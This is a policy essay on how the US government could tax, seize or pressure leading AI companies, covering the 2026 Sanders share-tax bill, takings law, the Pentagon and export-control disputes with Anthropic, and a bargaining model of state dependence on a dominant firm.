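Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most ambitious plan, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on June 18, 2026. It would impose a one-time tax of 50% on AI companies, payable in newly issued shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to issue 100 more and give them to the Treasury. The tax would cover any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI models, data centers, AI chips or advanced robotics.

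A commission of seven people, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would cast the government's votes and appoint as many directors as its shares allowed. Those directors could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit, and other shareholders couldn't sue them for it. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have 90 days to separate them. In the search case against Google, the government spent almost five years in court without winning a separation.

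The tax would in effect recur, because whenever a company issued more shares, it would have to give the Treasury an equal number. To raise $10 billion from investors, it would have to issue about $20 billion worth of shares. That would be a serious handicap for a company that sells shares to pay for data centers, and it would also make paying researchers in shares more expensive.

Jeremy Bearer-Friend, one of two law professors who designed the tax behind the bill, said their approach would not give the government a controlling stake, according to The Financial Express' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms*. An owner of exactly half the votes can block a decision but can't pass one alone. Many small shareholders never vote, though, so at an ordinary listed company a single owner of half the shares would usually win. Anthropic is different because its founders' company holds a special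 share with 50.1% of the general vote. The bill requires half of every class of shares, so the Treasury would presumably get a matching special share, and the two sides could end up deadlocked.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give every American more than $1,000. The payments would total $350 billion a year, and AI companies pay very little in dividends. The tax scholar Reuven Avi-Yonah points out in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* that the government would probably have to sell shares to raise the money. If the fund sold 5% of its shares every year, its 50% stake in each company would shrink to about 30% in ten years. The bill doesn't require the fund to sell shares for these payments, but without large dividends it isn't clear where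 else the money would come from.

The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026) lists no action since. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

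In *Sharing the Algorithm* (2025), Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose a one-time tax paid in shares, but they do not envision the government getting a controlling interest. They prefer shares to cash partly because a company that reports no profit can still have valuable shares.

Avi-Yonah thinks their proposal is a good start but gives the government too little power. He would add a golden share with control rights, like those Britain has used to regulate privatized utilities. A golden share is a better way to control a dominant company than a large holding of ordinary shares, because the government could keep its veto even if it sold all its other shares. But a veto only lets the government block what a company does, so the government couldn't use it to make the company build a safer model or serve a customer it has refused.

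OpenAI has discussed a much smaller stake. CTV News' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* cites a July Financial Times report that OpenAI had suggested giving the government 5% of its shares and having other leading American AI companies do the same. A fund modeled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue, would hold the shares. At early-December valuations, 5% of OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet together would be worth about $350 billion. Paying out a twentieth of that each year would give each American about $50.

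Trump said in June that he was exploring ways to give the public a stake in AI companies, but he had released no details as of July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect any voluntary deal to come without voting rights, and they see it as a way for companies to bribe the president to stall regulation. An analyst quoted by CTV News expects other countries to follow by demanding similar stakes in return for access to their markets, and twenty stakes of 5% would add up to the whole company.

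The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders agree with the senator that concentrated power is the most urgent risk from AI, but in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* they reach a very different conclusion about the remedy. They have long argued for public AI, meaning models that public bodies develop and run. A public model would give the government an alternative to a dominant company's products, but no control over the company.

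### Where a tax ends and a taking begins

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". Courts interpret "public use" broadly, so the government can expropriate property, but it must pay the owner, normally the market value. A tax requires no such payment. The government would therefore owe Anthropic's shareholders about $1.1 trillion for half of the company if Sanders's levy is a taking, and nothing if it is a tax.

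Reason's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argues that the levy is plainly a taking, whatever Congress calls it. An ordinary tax takes part of the income from a property or a sum of money based on its value, but this levy takes part of the property itself, including control over how the company uses it. If calling something a tax were enough to make it one, Congress could take the right to live in someone's house by calling it a tax payment.

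Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that shareholders would keep all their existing shares, which the new ones would only dilute. They also argue that courts are more likely to call it a tax when the government takes something interchangeable, such as money, than when it takes a particular object. Investors often treat listed shares like cash, but no court has decided whether they count as interchangeable for this purpose.

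However, shareholders would lose as much through dilution as they would if the government took half of their shares. Someone who owned 1% of the company before the levy would own 0.5% afterwards.

The best precedent for a tax paid in goods is a 1929 Supreme Court ruling that let Maryland collect a tenth of oyster packers' empty shells, or their value in money. Bearer-Friend and Polcz rely on it, but the Court read it narrowly in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). The government had ordered raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year, to keep prices stable. The Court held that this was a taking. It said the oyster case was different because wild oysters originally belonged to the state, while the raisins belonged to the growers.

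Sanders's bill declares AI a "public resource" built on humanity's collective intelligence, which would make AI companies look more like the oyster packers. But Congress can't make private shares public property just by saying so. The levy would probably fail under these precedents, although no court has ruled on a tax paid in newly issued shares. The Congressional Research Service says that companies or their shareholders may challenge the law's constitutionality, but offers no opinion on it.

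A second constitutional problem is that the federal government has to divide any "direct" tax, other than an income tax, among the states by population, which would be absurd for a tax on a few companies, many of them in California. The bill calls its levy an excise, a tax on an activity, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz think it could qualify as one. But they concede that its economic effect is closer to that of a property tax, which courts have treated as direct.

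Congress might do better to set the tax as a sum of money and let companies pay in shares at the market price. That would answer the objection that the government was demanding specific property. The tax would still need a legal basis other than ownership of a company, such as the company's income or sales. A company with enough cash could also pay in money and keep its shares.

### Who can order a seizure

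Even a government willing to pay needs legal authority to take a company. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies' managers kept running the mills on the government's behalf. Less than eight weeks later, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that the president had no power to do this alone, and Truman returned the mills. Congress hadn't authorized the seizure and had refused to grant a similar power in 1947.

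Justice Robert Jackson wrote in that case that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when the president acts against its wishes, and judges still rely on his opinion. *Youngstown* therefore limits the president much more than it limits the government as a whole. If Congress passed a law to nationalize an AI company and provided for compensation, the owners could generally sue for more money but couldn't get the company back.

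The steel companies got their mills back intact. An AI company might not regain sole control of its model, because eight weeks is plenty of time for the government to copy the weights. A court could order the government to delete its copies, but the company would have trouble checking that the government had complied.

The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act of 1950 against Anthropic in 2026, but the Act is not a power to nationalize. Its main provisions let the president:

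- make companies accept defense orders and fill them before other customers' orders;
- direct how companies allocate scarce materials, services and facilities;
- expand production with loans, purchases and promises to buy;
- require companies to provide information about their industry.

None of this lets the president take a company's shares or replace its managers. The original Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. Truman's lawyers had told the Supreme Court that the requisition procedures were too cumbersome for the steel crisis.

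The power over orders also has limits. Under the government's rules, a company may reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. The government could probably get priority access to an existing model. Whether it could make a company train a new model that lacks the usual refusals is much less clear, since the company could say it doesn't sell one. The maximum fine for willful disobedience is $10,000, which is trivial for a large company, but the penalty can also include up to a year in prison, a serious risk for its managers.

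A lesser-known section of the Selective Service Act of 1948 goes further. If a company refuses to fill certain military orders, the president can take possession of its plant and run it, for fair compensation. But the section covers "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons program. Congress wrote it with factories in mind, and an AI company would argue that it doesn't cover a model sold to millions of customers.

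### The price of half a company

At Anthropic's early-December value, half the company would cost about $1.1 trillion, or 21% of a year's federal revenue. Puri puts the federal deficit at about $2 trillion a year, so borrowing the money would increase one year's deficit by more than half. If shareholders demanded 30% above the market price, as they often do in takeovers, the cost would rise to $1.4 trillion.

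The government could spread the cost over decades by issuing bonds. At 4% interest, it would pay $44 billion a year on $1.1 trillion. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter, so for now taxpayers would have to cover all of it.

Officials might threaten the company first, hoping to buy at a lower price after its shares had fallen. Courts are supposed to exclude changes in value caused by the taking itself when setting compensation, but it would be hard to separate the effect of a threatened takeover from the effect of, say, a new safety law.

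A dominant company would cost far more. If it made $1 trillion a year in profit and investors valued it at 20 times that, it would be worth $20 trillion. Buying half would cost $10 trillion, which is almost two years of federal revenue and would increase the federal debt held by the public by roughly a third. The government's half of the profits, $500 billion a year, would cover the $400 billion in annual interest, but only if the company stayed about as profitable after the purchase.

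### What the government would hold afterwards

The economist Samuel Hammond argues that nationalizing an AI company would damage what the government took. The damage would depend partly on whether the government took the company's shares or only its assets. If it took the shares, the company would keep its contracts but also its debts, which in Anthropic's case would include commitments to spend almost $900 billion on computing. If the government took only the weights, it would avoid those commitments but would have to find its own chips to run the model.

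Much of the computing power that Anthropic uses belongs to cloud providers such as Google and Amazon. Cloud contracts sometimes let the supplier cancel if the customer changes hands. The US government could use the Defense Production Act to make American suppliers put its orders first, but it has no such power over TSMC's factories in Taiwan. If it seized an AI company, it might have to take control of data centers owned by even larger companies to be sure of the computing power.

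The weights would be the easiest asset to secure, but they would soon become outdated unless the researchers kept working. The government can't force the researchers to stay, because the Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude. It could pay them more, but public ownership makes this politically difficult.

The insurance company AIG ran into this problem in March 2009, when the US government controlled nearly 80% of it. AIG paid about $165 million in retention bonuses to staff in the unit whose trades had almost destroyed it. Its chief executive said the contracts were binding and the company needed these people to wind down the trades. The public was furious, and the House of Representatives voted to tax such bonuses at 90%, though the Senate never passed the bill. Leading AI researchers cost far more to employ than AIG's traders did in 2009, and they have many more employers to choose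 from.

Customers could leave too. The analyst quoted by CTV News thinks that even a 5% government stake would make businesses in Europe and Asia reconsider whether American AI companies are neutral and keep customers' data safe. A government could limit the losses by leaving the existing managers alone, as Truman mostly did with the steel mills, but it would get less control.

### AIG, General Motors and the railroads

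The US government has taken over very large companies quickly. On September 16, 2008, the Federal Reserve offered AIG a loan of up to $85 billion in exchange for 79.9% of the company. AIG's board accepted that evening because the alternative was bankruptcy, and the government replaced the chief executive within days.

The takeover of General Motors took longer. The company received its first emergency loans in December 2008, and the Obama administration forced out its chief executive the following March. It filed for bankruptcy on June 1, 2009. Forty days later, a new General Motors, about 61% owned by the US Treasury, bought its best assets.

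The law barely slowed either takeover, because both companies needed the money too badly to refuse. A large AIG shareholder sued, and in 2015 a federal judge found that the Federal Reserve had no authority to demand the shares. But he awarded no damages, because the shares would have been worthless without the loan. Just compensation can therefore be close to zero when a company is about to fail. An appeals court later ruled that the shareholder had no right to bring the claim.

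A dominant AI company with large profits could turn down such a loan. The government would then need an act of Congress and enough money to pay the market price. It has previously taken over an industry the country depended on. In December 1917, during the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson took control of almost all American railroads under a law Congress had passed the year before. The government paid the owners a yearly rent based on their average earnings over three years, and returned the railroads in March 1920.

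Most railroad staff stayed, but the government had to raise wages substantially, partly because workers were leaving for better-paid jobs in war industries. The takeover cost the Treasury more than $1 billion. The railroads' most valuable assets were tracks and locomotives, which remained useful no matter who quit.

Today's AI companies are less financially secure than a dominant one would be, and some might need a rescue. The Congressional Research Service expects AI investment to exceed $1 trillion worldwide in 2026, and notes that earlier investment booms in canals, railways and internet companies ended in slumps. Anthropic is losing money and has large computing bills. If investors lost confidence, it could end up in AIG's position, and the government could buy control for a small fraction of December's price.

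## The US government's pressure on Anthropic in 2026

The US government and Anthropic clashed twice in 2026. In February the Pentagon tried to make the company drop two limits on military use of its models, and in June the Commerce Department ordered it to keep its newest models away from foreigners. The government didn't use taxation or break-up in either clash. It has not tried to buy or seize Anthropic, and the company has not needed a rescue. But the clashes are the best evidence so far of how a leading AI company and its host state behave when they fight.

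### Two limits and two threats

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon didn't regard these limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company for up to $200 million over two years.

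That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. The limits were written terms that Anthropic couldn't enforce technically, and it couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

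On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies from working with it. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the limits, although it is doubtful that the Act allows this.

Anthropic pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. The contradiction didn't weaken the threats in February, since both penalties were still frightening. It mattered later in court, where the government had to show that it really thought Anthropic was dangerous.

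Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred everyone who does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

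Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. In a memo to his staff that later leaked, Amodei called the deal's safety protections "safety theater".

The Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic anyway. Hegseth formally signed the designation on March 3, relying on a memo in which his under secretary, Emil Michael, called the company hostile. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon and Anthropic never reached an agreement.

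### How far the designations reached

The Pentagon based its action on two laws. One, from 2010, lets the defense secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems, such as those for intelligence or for commanding troops, if an adversary might sabotage those systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives a similar power.

Hegseth's announcement went much further than the 2010 law allows, as the government's lawyers admitted in court. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the government's lawyers confirmed that contractors could use Claude for other customers, and could even use it under a general license to write software for a military system.

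The announcement hurt Anthropic before lawyers narrowed its scope. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company to ask what the measures meant for them. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to the Pentagon. Some contractors may also avoid Claude even where the law lets them use it. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely. A government can therefore hurt a company by threatening something it has no legal power to do, at least until a court rules that it lacks that power.

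### One designation fell and the other survived

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts on March 9, because each law has its own route of appeal. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation under the 2010 law on March 26, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on doing business with the company. The government appealed but didn't ask for an emergency stay, so her order remained in force.

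The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., was less sympathetic to Anthropic. On April 8 it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". The judges weighed that harm against their reluctance to manage how the military obtained AI during a war.

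Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, made her final ruling on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and the Fifth Amendment by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic didn't fit the 2010 law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

The government's only written justification was Michael's four-page memo, which warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and it no longer disputed that Anthropic had no access to models already installed on Pentagon systems. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust a company that had been so hostile in the press. Lin thought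 the government's behavior contradicted this. Hegseth had considered declaring Claude essential, Michael had kept negotiating, and officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for cybersecurity.

The judge's ruling left the Pentagon free to buy AI from another company. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

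The government told the D.C. Circuit that the California decision did not affect the other designation because the two were made under different laws (MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026)). On September 25 the court upheld that designation 2 to 1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude was a national security risk in its systems, whether the Pentagon or its contractors put it there (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)).

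Katsas had explained part of his thinking at a hearing in May. He said it hardly matters whether Anthropic can tamper with the model the Pentagon is using now, because the Pentagon will need a new, totally different one in three months. This is a good point about AI companies in general, because customers who buy frontier models have to keep trusting the developer, unlike the buyer of a fighter jet, who can inspect it and keep it for decades. It is a weaker reason for singling out Anthropic, since OpenAI and Google also train new models every few months. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in September, said at the same hearing that she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

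On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, including one before all its judges. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those that have shown no hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

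Three days after Hegseth's announcement, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) called the designation political theater that wouldn't last. That was right about the ban on all business with Anthropic, which lasted 27 days, but wrong about the narrower exclusion, which the Pentagon has kept in force since March. The Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude without the designation, so the main thing it gained from the dispute was the power to keep Claude out of its contractors' military work too.

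### The June export-control order

The second clash began on June 2, when Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to show the government their most advanced models before release. The government would have up to 30 days to review them, and the order expressly said that it created no licensing requirement (HSF Kramer, 2026).

Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that no foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a license. The ban covered foreigners working for American companies, including Anthropic itself. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the general public and presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality. It suspended both models for all users within about a day.

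Anthropic said the government believed it had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5, or get around the safeguards that stop it from giving dangerous help. The company replied that other models on the market carried the same risks. It denied that a narrow potential jailbreak justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. It still obeyed. Willfully violating export controls carries up to 20 years in prison, compared with one year under the Defense Production Act.

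The government had used export controls to keep advanced chips out of China but had never before enforced them against access to an AI model, as Lawfare noted. Under these rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. But someone who uses Fable 5 receives only its answers, not its weights, and most of those answers don't exist until the user asks a question. The Commerce Department has said that potential access of this kind isn't a release, according to Harvard Law Review. The department might have put the models on its list of controlled items instead, but the Trump administration had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for them.

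Anthropic could have raised these points in court, but the order ended before a judge was likely to rule on them. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that safeguards were in place to let certain trusted partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 (Tech Policy Press). On June 30 he lifted the remaining restrictions (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026), and Anthropic restored both models the next day.

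### A licensing system without a license

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that officials weren't very worried about Fable 5 and just wanted to hurt a company they were feuding with. Anthropic's history with the Pentagon makes this plausible. But the government soon put similar pressure on OpenAI, which had made a deal with the Pentagon in February. On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organizations the government had vetted. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), OpenAI said this shouldn't become "the long-term default" but was the best way to get the models to everyone else.

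The government apparently didn't need to give OpenAI an order. It had shown two weeks earlier, with its order against Anthropic, that it would pull a model from the market, so its later request to OpenAI probably carried a credible threat. OpenAI may also have cooperated to stay on good terms with an important customer.

Several commentators concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reached this conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, as did the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation in *What Should Be Done* (2026) and Lawfare in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

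A developer releasing a frontier model can in theory ignore the review, but in practice it waits for approval because it knows the government may respond with export controls or some other measure. The administration finished a more detailed framework in early August but didn't publish it, and in November The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it.

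Just Security argues that the administration couldn't have created an official license without an existing statute or a new act of Congress, and that courts would quickly have stopped it from trying. A voluntary system avoids this problem because there is no formal refusal for a developer to challenge. It also gives developers no published standard to meet, which makes it easier for officials to be harsher on companies they dislike. None of the four levers covers this form of state control. It works best on companies that release new models often, since each release gives the government another chance to object.

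### What the clashes cost Anthropic

| Measure | Demand | Outcome by late November |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, February 27 | No federal agency uses Claude | Lin blocked it |
| Hegseth's ban, February 27 | No military contractor does business with Anthropic | Lin blocked it |
| Designation under the 2010 law | No Claude in national security systems | Lin blocked it |
| Designation under the 2018 law | No Claude in Pentagon systems, including through contractors | In force |
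| Export-control order, June 12 | No foreigner uses Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a license | Commerce lifted it on June 30 |

The Pentagon's own business was never very important to Anthropic financially. Their agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 1% of Anthropic's revenue run rate at the end of 2025 and about 0.1% in October 2026.

The ban on business with contractors was a much bigger threat. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Its reported growth rates imply revenue of about $33 billion in the first nine months of the year, so losing, say, $3 billion would have hurt the company but not destroyed it. The damage would have been worse if Hegseth's announcement had been applied literally, because Anthropic would also have lost its cloud providers.

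The June order kept two models off the market for 19 days. At Anthropic's May run rate of $47 billion a year, all of its products would have brought in about $2.4 billion in that time. Anthropic probably lost far less, because the order left its older models on sale. Revenue growth slowed sharply after May, and some customers may have decided that Claude was unreliable. But price competition and the end of Anthropic's catch-up with OpenAI are also plausible causes of the slowdown, and the revenue figures aren't enough to tell how much each contributed.

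Investors didn't seem very worried. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in its November offering, according to ABC News, even though the designation under the 2018 law was in force. Investors may have expected the courts to protect the company, or thought that any future export-control order would end as quickly as the last one. The offering doesn't show what they would have paid if Hegseth's broader ban had survived.

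### What they cost the government

The government's costs are harder to estimate in dollars. Agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off or suspended their staff's access to Claude in late February and early March, and had to find substitutes. Trade associations told the California court that contractors were rebuilding products that contained Claude. By April, some agencies wanted Anthropic's newest technology. News reports cited in Lin's ruling said that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos.

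The June order hurt American allies. Foreign cybersecurity teams had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in their software and lost access along with everyone else. Ball called the order "baffling" because the administration was loosening controls on chip sales to China at the same time. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that other countries would conclude they shouldn't build their future on American AI. That could undermine the government's goal of having the world use American models, but nobody has measured how many foreign customers left.

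Civilian agencies and contractors had to replace Claude, and foreign governments had to manage without Mythos, but Hegseth and Lutnick felt few of these effects themselves. This may be one reason the government acted so readily, and it means that harm to the state as a whole doesn't reliably predict what individual officials will do.

### What a dominant company would change

People who agree with Thompson or Smith that force decides who is in control can cite the events of June as evidence. Anthropic obeyed the order within about a day, even though it thought the order was wrong. OpenAI then limited its own release, although it too disliked the arrangement.

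The events of February support a different reading. The president and the defense secretary threatened Anthropic with exclusion from government work, the loss of many commercial partners and possible criminal penalties. The company never agreed to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Nine months later it was several times larger, and a federal judge had ruled that much of the government's punishment was illegal.

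These readings are compatible because the government wanted different things in February and June. In February it wanted Anthropic to supply its technology on new terms, which the company could refuse while it waited for a court to rule. In June it wanted Anthropic to stop selling a product. The government found it harder to make Anthropic cooperate than to make it stop, even though the company was far from dominant.

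Anthropic kept its terms, but the harshest measure against it was in force for less than a month. The company survived because Lin blocked that measure and the government obeyed her, so its success doesn't show that a company can defy its host state. It is unknown what would have happened if officials had ignored the injunction or persuaded Congress to authorize the ban.

Anthropic's obedience in June doesn't show that a dominant company would obey, either. The government never had to send anyone to a data center to make Anthropic comply. Complying cost the company a few weeks of sales of two models, a much smaller threat to it than prosecution. A company ordered to shut down most of its business or hand over its weights would have far more reason to resist.

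The government also had alternatives to Claude. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors. When Fable 5 became unavailable in June, customers could use Anthropic's older models or buy from a competitor. Customers of a dominant company would have no comparable rival to buy from.

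## When the state cannot do without the company

A government can have the police, the courts and the legislature on its side and still back down from punishing a company, because doing so would cut off something the country needs. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in February 2026, it didn't face this problem because it could turn to OpenAI. A simple bargaining model shows how much difference such an alternative makes.

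### What the state gains and loses

Suppose a government wants something worth $300 billion from a dominant AI company. If the two sides fight over it, the company's service stops until its customers have replaced it, and each month without it costs the country $50 billion. The government comes out ahead only if

G > L × T

where G is the gain, L is the monthly loss and T is the number of months that replacement takes.

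If replacement takes three months, the country loses $150 billion and the government is $150 billion ahead. If it takes twelve months, the country loses $600 billion and the government would have done better to leave the company alone. The break-even point is six months. The government has the same army and laws in both cases, but in the second its threat isn't credible, because the company's managers can work out that the government would be worse off if it carried it out.

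Officials would have to guess how long replacement takes. If they thought three months and twelve months were equally likely, the expected loss would be $375 billion and they should hold back. Acting would make sense only if they were more than two-thirds sure of the shorter time.

It also matters whether the gain recurs. If the government gains $300 billion every year, it would recover the cost of even a twelve-month interruption in two years. But a president who faces an election in one year would take the blame for the interruption and might not be in office when the benefits arrive.

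In the model so far, a fight between the state and the company stops the service. Collecting a tax doesn't stop it, so the company would have to withdraw the service itself and lose the income. If it made $40 billion a month, a twelve-month shutdown would cost it $480 billion, more than the $300 billion tax it was trying to avoid. Its threat to shut down therefore wouldn't be credible. Being indispensable protects the company less from a tax it can afford than from closure or a clumsy seizure, which could interrupt the service whatever the company did.

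### Which side needs the other more

The bank rescues of 2008 are a good test of this, because neither the United States nor Britain could do without its banks. *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts* (Culpepper and Reinke, 2014) compares how the two governments treated banks healthy enough to refuse public money. Both governments wanted every large bank to take part, so that accepting the money wouldn't mark a bank as weak.

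In the United States, Wells Fargo and JP Morgan would have preferred to stay out of the 2008 bank bailout. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson told the head of Wells Fargo that if he refused, his regulator would declare the bank short of capital the next day. Both banks gave in. In Britain, HSBC refused to take part in the government's bailout and made clear that it would sue if the government insisted. The government let it stay out.

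American banks had much better access to senior officials than British ones, so lobbying doesn't explain why the US government got a better deal when it bailed out its banks. Culpepper and Reinke attribute the difference to where the banks earned their money. Wells Fargo did almost all its business in the United States and JP Morgan about three quarters, so an angry American regulator could ruin their future profits. HSBC made only about a fifth of its profits in Britain, so it had less to fear from British regulators. The US government got the right to buy bank shares cheaply later, which earned it more than $4 billion from the nine largest banks. By 2012 the British government had a paper loss of £32 billion on the two weak banks it had rescued.

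A dominant AI company that earned most of its income in its host country would be in Wells Fargo's position. It would need the country's customers at least as much as the country needed it.

### A rival, or a way to keep the service running

The government's threat becomes credible again if the company has a nearly equal rival. If the rival could immediately provide 90% of the service, the monthly loss would fall to $5 billion, and a year's disruption would cost only $60 billion. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* makes a similar point. It credits Anthropic's success in its disputes with the government largely to its indispensable technology, but says this advantage lasts only while Anthropic has a meaningful lead over the second company. The leading companies are now almost level, and a court order did more to protect Anthropic than its indispensability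 did.

The rival would need enough computing power as well as a good model. If the dominant company served four fifths of all customers, a rival that served the rest would have to grow fivefold to replace it. The government could speed this up by making data-center owners rent the dominant company's chips to the rival. This would be harder in older industries, where a competitor couldn't move into a factory and make its own product there the next day.

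The government might also force the company to keep working. If this preserved 60% of the service's value, the monthly loss would be $20 billion, and a twelve-month fight would cost $240 billion, less than the government stands to gain.

| Case | Monthly loss | Months | Total loss | Result of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick replacement | $50 billion | 3 | $150 billion | $150 billion gain |
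| Slow replacement | $50 billion | 12 | $600 billion | $300 billion loss |
| Slow replacement, but a rival covers 90% at once | $5 billion | 12 | $60 billion | $240 billion gain |
| Slow replacement, but the state keeps 60% running | $20 billion | 12 | $240 billion | $60 billion gain |

The government could more easily compel the company to run an existing model than to do the research behind the next one, so the service would gradually become less useful. If the service began at full value and lost five percentage points a month, a year of compulsion would cost $165 billion and the government should still act. At ten points a month, the cost would be about $325 billion and the threat would fail again. An old model might do the accounts well enough for years, but it would be a poor defense against hackers using new ones.

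The size of the loss depends on who relies on the company. The whole economy might rely on it, the government might need it for its own work, or the armed forces might be unable to fight without it.

### The economy's dependence

Financial markets already depend heavily on AI. AI companies make up about a third of the US stock market and 45% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, according to Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026). If AI shares fell by a fifth, the index would fall by 9% even if every other share held its value. The article also cites a Bloomberg report that investors planned to put about $700 billion into the industry this year.

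These figures cover a whole industry, including chipmakers and cloud providers, so they don't show that the economy depends on any one developer. They also show how a government could cause damage before it acted, since share prices would fall as soon as investors expected a seizure, while the company's customers might not notice any change for months. Dependence in daily business is harder to measure, though Anthropic's customers still had alternatives during the June withdrawal.

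In his 1982 article "The Market as Prison", the political scientist Charles Lindblom explained how fear of this kind of damage restrains governments. *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly 2007) summarizes the argument. A government can order people to pay taxes, but it can't order them to build factories or hire workers, so it has to make these things worth their while. If a reform makes investment less attractive, businesses invest less, unemployment rises and voters blame the government. Officials expect this, so they drop the reform.

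Lindblom called the effect an "automatic punishing recoil" because it happens without anyone lobbying or even intending to punish the government. Each business owner just responds to lower expected profits. Farrelly gives the example of doubling the minimum wage overnight. Many voters might like the idea, but no major party would do it, because it could destroy jobs.

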